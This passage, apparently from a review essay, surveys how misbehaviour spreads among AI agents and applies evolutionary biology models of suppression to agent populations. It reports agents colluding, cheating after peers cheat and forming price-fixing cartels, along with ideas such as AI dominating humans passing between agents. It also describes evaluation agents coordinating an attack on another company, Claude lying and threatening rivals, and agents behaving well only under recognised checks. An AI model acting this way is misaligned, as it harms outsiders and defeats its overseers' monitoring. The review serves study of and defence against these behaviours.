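Training therefore seems to have made collusion less likely to start successfully, without preventing what followed when it did. If the eight agents chose independently at the rates above, at least four would collude in the first round 98% of the time with the original model, 78% with DPO and 31% with GRPO. Across many separate groups, even a rare success would still have many chances to occur.

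The rise in collusion looks partly like real imitation. According to the appendix, all participants were rewarded when collusion succeeded, including those who hadn't colluded, so an agent that joined an already successful group gained nothing extra unless some of the others dropped out. But the experiment didn't vary what agents saw separately from how well the group had done, so it can't show whether agents were copying the others or guarding against another failure.

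The word "collusion" also makes the result sound worse than it is. In the example the paper reproduces, the agents decide whether to invest in a shared pool. When they succeed, nobody loses, and the message describes the outcome as successful cooperation. The experiment shows peers' behaviour overriding a trained preference, but not that agents will join in conduct they recognise as harmful.

Training worked better in a third test, in which two sides bargained over a number such as a noise limit. The DPO-trained agents proposed moves against their own side's interest at a low rate in all six rounds, while other agents did so increasingly, especially when heavily outnumbered.

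### Ideas that agents pass on

A harmful idea spreads further if it leads the agents that adopt it to recruit others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent in a six-agent coding team to promote a cause with messages refined over many trials to spread between agents. Agents counted as converts only if they wrote support for the cause into their own memory files.

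Mostly harmless causes, such as devotion to whales, spread more readily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, the idea usually failed to reach the rest of the team. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

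Agents can't be warned about an influence that nobody has noticed. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents in a chain to love a number that the model happened to associate with an animal. The agents passed on their enthusiasm for the number without naming the animal. The first agent then named lions as its favourite about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth about twice as often.

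This influence faded along the chain, and by the sixth agent it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested. In a chain of three, numbers chosen to make agents more or less truthful changed the last agent's accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The effect is small, but a filter that searches messages for harmful content would miss it. The associations differ between models, so mixing models in a chain might stop the influence from spreading.

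Warnings from other agents can also reduce cheating. In Vaid's experiments, one cheater among six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were less effective after the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

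Reminding agents of their original instructions may be less useful than reinforcing traits they already have. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that in social dilemma games, the drift towards antisocial behaviour often worsened when the instructions were repeated, but lessened when the traits were reinforced. Agents that notice misconduct also need some way to stop it. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to prevent its spread.

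### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Agents can also join one another in conduct that benefits the group and harms people outside it. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product. Each paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

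For the sellers, this is a social dilemma. Suppose four sellers buy at 10 and sell at 14, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, dividing equally if prices are the same. Each seller earns 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 wins every customer and earns 399, but if they all keep undercutting one another, the price falls towards 10 and their profits disappear. The seller that cuts its price is the defector, although it helps customers.

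The agents also colluded without any direct messages, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public board. A public board can make this easy. If the other three sellers match a price of 13.99 before any customer buys, the seller that cut its price earns 99.75 instead of 100, so it has no reason to cut, and no agent needs to promise anything. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, since fierce competition would also make prices equal, but at a level close to 10.

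Measures that restrain defectors would therefore strengthen this cartel. Reputation would help the sellers identify the one that cut its price, and peer punishment would let them penalise it. Even an agent that gives up some of its own profit for the others would be a more dependable cartel member. The automatic sanctions described earlier had the opposite effect because an operator applied them on behalf of customers.

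### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In 2026, a group of OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently on a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. They called themselves a "swarm", and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the group probably made its members' individual failures worse by justifying the attack and making them more capable of it. If so, testing the agents one at a time could have missed the danger, as it would with the ten agents whose thresholds differed by one.

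Anderson is unsure how strong the influence was. An agent would probably have found the others' messages only if it was already looking for a way to cheat, so it may have used its peers' example to justify something it was doing anyway. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks. When Anderson wrote in August, it was unclear how much safety training the models had received, and outside investigations were still under way.

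According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another. Training agents to compete instead can create other problems. Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a business simulation after Anthropic trained it to run businesses and resist hostile agents. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

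Anderson also expects groups that form this way to pursue more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help. The incident only partly supports this. The agents seem to have sought one another out mainly after getting stuck, but the group kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to its evaluation.

If one agent misbehaves in a particular situation, others running the same model may well do so too, including one assigned to monitor them. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always run a different model from the agents they check, ideally one from a different family.

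## What carries over from evolutionary biology to AI agents

Genes, cells and worker insects can gain at the expense of the body or colony they belong to, yet most bodies and colonies work well. Biologists explain this largely by suppression, in which the majority keeps a selfish minority from profiting. Similar reasoning might apply to AI agents that share a server. But agents differ from organisms in how they reproduce, change and meet, so some results of evolutionary theory carry over better than others.

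### How organisms suppress selfish parts

Most genes have an equal chance of reaching each offspring, so a gene usually does better only if the whole organism does. But some genes can improve their own odds. A gene on the X chromosome, for example, can skew a father's offspring towards daughters, which puts more copies of the gene in the next generation but may lower the organism's success. In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that the other genes would suppress such genes, because nearly all the others share the harm and far outnumber them. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) quotes Leigh's later comparison of the genome to a "parliament of genes" that stops small cabals from profiting.

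Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, found that a gene that suppresses a cheat spreads if suppression reduces the organism's fitness less than the cheating does. In one of their examples, suppression reduces the number of offspring by 15%, and a cheat of strength k reduces it by a share of 0.9k^1.5. A cheat of strength 0.2 reduces it by 8% and escapes suppression, while one of strength 0.4 reduces it by 23%, so a suppressor spreads and the cheat dies out. Selection also tends to make cheats stronger, and many become harmful enough for suppressors to spread.

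The number of genes makes little difference as long as only a small share of them gains from the cheating. If cheats and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion over time is about kθ/(1 − θ), where θ is the share that gains. With k = 0.6 and θ = 4%, that is 0.025. But suppression is not universal. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

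Insect workers also police one another. In many species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and other workers often eat these eggs. One explanation is that workers can be more closely related to the queen's sons than to one another's. On the scale Frank uses, a worker's relatedness is 1/2 to the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2n) to other workers' sons, where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. When n is 1, a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons (0.75 against 0.5). When n is 10, she is more closely related to the queen's sons (0.5 against 0.3), so workers gain by eating one another's eggs.

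But relatedness can't explain the whole pattern. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species. In 43 of them, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's, yet workers produced less than 10% of the males in 30 of those 43 species. Hammond and Keller think this is largely because workers' unchecked egg-laying takes time from foraging and raising young, which makes the colony less productive. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers in one ant species start policing only once the colony has grown large, although their relatedness stays the same.

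Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argued that self-restraint among relatives is not enough to build complex groups, which also need mutual policing. In the simplest version of his model, a member's success is

(1 − ca) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

where a is how much the member invests in policing, c is the cost of policing, z is the member's selfishness, and ā and z̄ are the group's averages. The first factor is what the member has left after policing, the second its share of the group's resources, and the third the group's output.

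Without policing, selfishness settles at 1 − r and success at r, where r is a member's average relatedness to its group, including itself. In a group of four unrelated members, r is 1/4, so each member achieves only a quarter of the success it would have if everyone showed full restraint. Policing spreads when rare if c is less than 1 − r, which is 0.75 in this group. Among close relatives with r = 0.9, members already restrain themselves enough to keep success at 0.9, and policing spreads only if c is below 0.1.

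### Who gains from suppression

The common condition is that those who suppress selfishness, or their relatives, lose less by suppressing it than by leaving it alone. A suppressor gene easily meets this condition because it is in the same body as the cheat and suffers the full harm. Agents that share a service split the harm between them. In the public goods game with 64 players, one defection reduces the combined payoff of the other 63 by 1.97 units, but each player's payoff by only 0.03. Together they would gain if they gave up less than 1.97 units to prevent it, but an agent acting alone would gain only if it gave up less than 0.03.

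Frank's model seems more favourable to large groups, since with 64 unrelated members policing spreads if c is below 0.98. The members have so little success that even a tiny improvement is proportionally large. At c = 0.5, a lone member that invests 0.1 in policing raises its success from 0.0156 to 0.0163, a gain of about 4%. Reproduction in proportion to success would favour that member, but a user who compared absolute differences under the Fermi rule, with β = 10, would copy it with a probability of only 50.2%.

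The genome also has a fixed majority of genes that can't gain from a skewed sex ratio. In a public goods game, every agent can gain by defecting, so each has an interest in suppressing the others' defection but not its own. An operator that collects a small fee from everyone and does the policing itself avoids both problems. There is a biological parallel in Frank's work, where members with more resources do most of the policing when the same effort uses up a smaller share of what they have.

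Frank's model also suggests that removing enforcement is risky. If competing takes few resources, members under heavy policing may invest more in competition, because policing cancels part of their investment. Frank compares them to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes them burst at the surface. By the same logic, an operator that switched off its monitoring might end up with worse behaviour than if it had never monitored its agents.

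Cancer is the best-known case of failed suppression. The cells of a body descend from one cell and begin with nearly identical genes, but mutations still produce cells that multiply at the body's expense. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation: limiting cell division, dying when required, dividing labour, sharing resources and maintaining the environment around the cells. Complex multicellular life evolved at least seven times, and the paper reports that cancer or similar growths are widespread across it.

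*Principles of cooperation across systems* notes that cheats are harder to detect and suppress in larger groups. But whales and elephants get less cancer than expected from their number of cells, which is consistent with large bodies having evolved stronger defences. A large service may therefore need more enforcement per agent than a small one, but size alone doesn't make suppression impossible.

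Suppression usually fails gradually. Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, describes how cheating becomes advantageous for cells as mutations disable their internal checks, as inflammation and ageing damage the surrounding tissue, and as some cells escape the immune system. Salzet compares this with enforcement in societies to organise ideas, not as a formal model. For AI agents, the comparison suggests checking whether each safeguard still works, because the loss of one may have no visible effect until others fail too.

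### Does payoff determine copying?

The models of spreading used so far generally assume that payoff determines which traits are copied, copying is accurate, new variants arise at random, generations are slow, individuals do not foresee selection, and partners meet at random. AI agents can break each of these assumptions, and the effect on the predictions depends on which one they break.

As Willis and colleagues acknowledge, real users also weigh the trouble of switching. Suppose a defector's payoff is 0.5 higher than a cooperator's, and users treat switching in either direction as a loss of 0.6. Under the Fermi rule with β = 10, a cooperator's user then copies the defector 27% of the time instead of 99%, while a defector's user almost never copies the cooperator. Reluctance to switch therefore slows the spread of defectors but does not reverse it.

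The direction of selection can change if people choose agents for other reasons. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their descendants as the units of selection, because these are what developers copy, modify, distil into successors or abandon. A model's conduct on a shared service may be a small part of why people choose it. If people choose a model because it is the best at coding, its behaviour on APIs will spread too, whether it floods them without benefiting users or shows restraint that leaves them worse off. We can then no longer predict that higher-earning behaviour will spread, only that the habits of popular models will.

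The order of events also matters. In Jha and colleagues' simple model, defectors won when agents played before comparing energy, and cooperators won when the comparison came first. A user who switches to whatever has just worked best is comparing after play, which is the order that favored defectors. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has tested the order of events in real deployments.

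Judging agents on older results probably wouldn't make cooperators win as they do in the model, either. In the model, the winner also takes the loser's energy, but a user who adopts another user's assistant gets none of that user's earnings. Jha and colleagues leave open what leads self-copying programs to evolve one order instead of another.

### Inheritance and new variants

Digital copying can be more faithful than any biological inheritance. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that makes exact copies of its own weights replicates but does not evolve, because the copies never vary. But selection can still act on differences that already exist between models. If a service hosts one greedy model and one restrained one, exact copies of the greedy model can take over, and copying errors will not make them less greedy.

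Hintze also tested replication with errors. A coding agent wrote a 1,791-byte program that trained a small language model to write out the same program, which could then train the next model. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the others had fatal errors. Hintze then added comments that did not affect how the program ran. One copying error in a comment survived, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

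Hintze asked nine leading models to write such a program, and five produced one that worked. Passing on everything a large model knows is much harder. When Hintze had a small pre-trained model teach its successor, the successor received an almost exact copy of the program but only part of the knowledge. Hintze considers this method infeasible for large models at present. For now, the agents most likely to evolve are those whose prompts, memories or tools change while the underlying model stays the same.

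Such traits can also fail to pass on. Suppose that greedy assistants leave 1.2 successors each and restrained ones 0.8, as in the earlier example, but that greedy ones are rare. If a share u of their successors lose the trait, the greedy share is multiplied by about 1.5 × (1 − u) in each generation, so greed spreads only if u is below one-third. A developer that updates a model can also end a long-established behaviour or introduce a new one in every copy at once, which has no close parallel in animals.

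Evolutionary models also usually treat mutations as blind, but in breeder scenarios people direct the changes, and in ecosystem scenarios agents might do so themselves. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compared blind selection with two alternatives. In one, individuals pass on what they have learned, and in the other they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. Lo and Zhao proved that each addition speeds up adaptation if learning is effective enough. Under blind selection, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start.

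Faster adaptation can also lead to worse results. In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and only one action succeeds in each generation. If action A succeeds 70% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 70% of its members choose A, because some then survive whatever happens. A lineage in which 50% choose A grows about 8% less per generation in the long run. If an evaluator wrongly rewards a 90% share, a lineage that starts at 50% will end up growing about 14% less than the best rate, which is worse than where it started. Trying more variants will only make it reach that point sooner.

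Directed change makes predictions about rare newcomers less reliable, because the invasion formulas describe one new defector at a time, while many agents may work out the same selfish tactic in the same week. Directed change can also help cooperation spread. In the earlier example of conditional cooperators in groups of four, cooperation grew only if it started above 30% of the population. Cooperators arriving one at a time would rarely reach that level, but a developer could pass it in a day by changing the default settings of a popular assistant.

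### Speed and foresight

The replicator equation predicts the same end state if every process speeds up equally, but AI agents can spread faster than the processes that restrain them. Suppose that 1% of assistants defect, each defector earns 0.5 more per day than a cooperator, and the operator takes a week to impose penalties. If every user compares earnings with one other user each day, under the Fermi rule with β = 10, defectors reach about 71% of assistants before the first penalty. If users compare earnings only once a month on average, defectors reach about 1.3%. A penalty strong enough to deter defectors in the long run may therefore come too late to keep them from spreading widely.

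A language model can read about or infer how its developers choose models, so it could behave well in order to be chosen. Animals don't behave well in anticipation of a breeder choosing among their young. Foresight sometimes helps cooperation, since an agent that expects a fine for defecting can avoid defecting before anyone has been fined. But the social dilemma remains, because a far-sighted agent in the public goods game still earns more by keeping its unit unless its choice affects what others do later.

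Foresight also makes behaviour under observation less predictive of behaviour elsewhere. In the public goods game with four players, an operator that checks 10% of rounds needs a penalty above 5 to deter defection. If an agent can recognise 80% of the checks in advance and cooperates only during those, it defects in 92% of rounds and gains an average of 0.46 per round. The operator catches it in only 2% of rounds, so the penalty has to exceed 23 to deter it. Selection based on the checks would then favour both agents that cooperate and agents that recognise the checks.

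An agent that foresaw selection might also choose how much its successors would vary. Natural selection generally lowers mutation rates, but they never reach zero in organisms because accurate copying takes resources and chance effects limit selection. Hintze notes that a language model could reach zero, and asks whether a capable model would prefer exact copies or the chance to adapt. If it chose exact copies, new variants would stop arriving, contrary to the usual expectation, and whatever behaviour was common at the time, selfish or not, could persist.

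### Partners and identical copies

If partners do not meet at random, cooperators may benefit one another more than they benefit defectors. Hamilton's rule, as *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* states it, gives the condition. Selection favours helping if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipients and r is their relatedness to the helper. In the public goods game with four players, a contributor gives up 0.5 and the other three gain 1.5 in total, so r has to exceed one-third. With 64 players, the figures are 0.97 and 1.97, and r has to exceed 0.49.

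Relatedness (r) in Hamilton's rule measures how much more likely the recipients of a behaviour are to share it than a random member of the population. Identical copies of a model therefore do not automatically have r = 1, which would make them contribute in both games. If all agents run the same model and meet at random, sharing the model does not raise r above zero. The behaviour can also depend on the prompt, so two copies with identical weights are unrelated with respect to greed if one is told to be greedy and the other to show restraint.

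Copies that serve different users also lack the shared interest that unites the cells of a body. Most body cells leave no descendants in the next generation, but their genes still pass on through the body's eggs or sperm. When an assistant holds back, its own user loses 0.5 units and other users gain a total of 1.5. It has no reason to hold back if its instructions count only its own user, but it would if they treated a unit for other users as worth more than a third of a unit for its own. In Anthropic's experiment, the three copies that locked one another out of a shared machine had the same model weights but incompatible tasks.

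The developer's interest is different again, because it depends on market share. Suppose a developer's agents serve a share m of users in random groups of four. Each contribution costs one of its users 0.5 and brings its other users an average total of 1.5 × m, so contributing raises its users' total earnings if m is above one-third. But a rival's agents that never contribute receive the same benefits without the cost, which leaves their users 0.5 ahead. If users compare earnings, a developer with half the market could therefore make its own users richer by training its agents to cooperate and still lose them to the rival.

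Operators can create assortment deliberately by grouping agents according to their past behaviour. Grouping them by model would help only if agents running the same model behaved alike. It would also put copies of a greedy model on the same server, which they could overload.

### Five classical predictions

The table sets five predictions of evolutionary theory beside the evidence from AI agents.

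| Classical prediction | Evidence from AI agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators do better in small groups | The collective share was higher in groups of 4 than in groups of 64 in all three of Willis and colleagues' games | Supported |
| Repeated contact supports cooperation | Aggressive agents usually lost in long two-player games, and fixed partners cooperated more in CoopEval | Supported for pairs |
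| Reputation supports cooperation among strangers | Cooperation rose in the three experiments that compared agents with and without it, though by very different amounts | Supported, strength uncertain |
| Peer punishment raises contributions | Contributions fell in all six of Teo's models and in several of Bin Tareaf's | Contradicted for the models tested |
| Local interaction protects cooperators | Jha and colleagues' programs rarely stole with or without it; the selection experiments with language models did not vary it | Untested for language models |

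Only some of these verdicts rest on evidence about which agents would spread. The evidence on group size, and some of the evidence on repeated contact, comes from populations in which successful agents replaced others. The comparisons for reputation and punishment mostly used fixed groups, so they show how agents behaved but not which ones would spread. The verdict on punishment applies only to penalties that agents imposed on one another, since automatic sanctions by an operator sharply reduced collusion.

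### End states and timing

Evolutionary models usually describe where a population would settle if conditions stayed the same, but are much less informative about how long that would take. The 2,000 generations in Willis and colleagues' simulations would take 167 years if users reconsidered their assistants once a month, but 83 days if agents copied one another every hour.

Populations may never reach some of the end states that models predict. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, reanalysed Frank's model with explicit genetics. Their long-term predictions matched Frank's, but they also found stable mixtures of members that police and members that do not. A population could eventually leave such a mixture, but this would take on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate. At one mutation per 100,000 copies, that is about ten billion generations,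 which is longer than most species last.

New variants arise much more often among AI agents. At the rate of 0.25% that Willis and colleagues used, the same scaling would give about 160,000 generations, and directed changes could shorten this further. But conditions also change faster, as developers release new models, operators change rate limits, and users find new tasks, often within months. A population of agents may therefore spend most of its time moving towards an end state without reaching one, and its behaviour at any moment will depend heavily on where it started and how quickly users switch.
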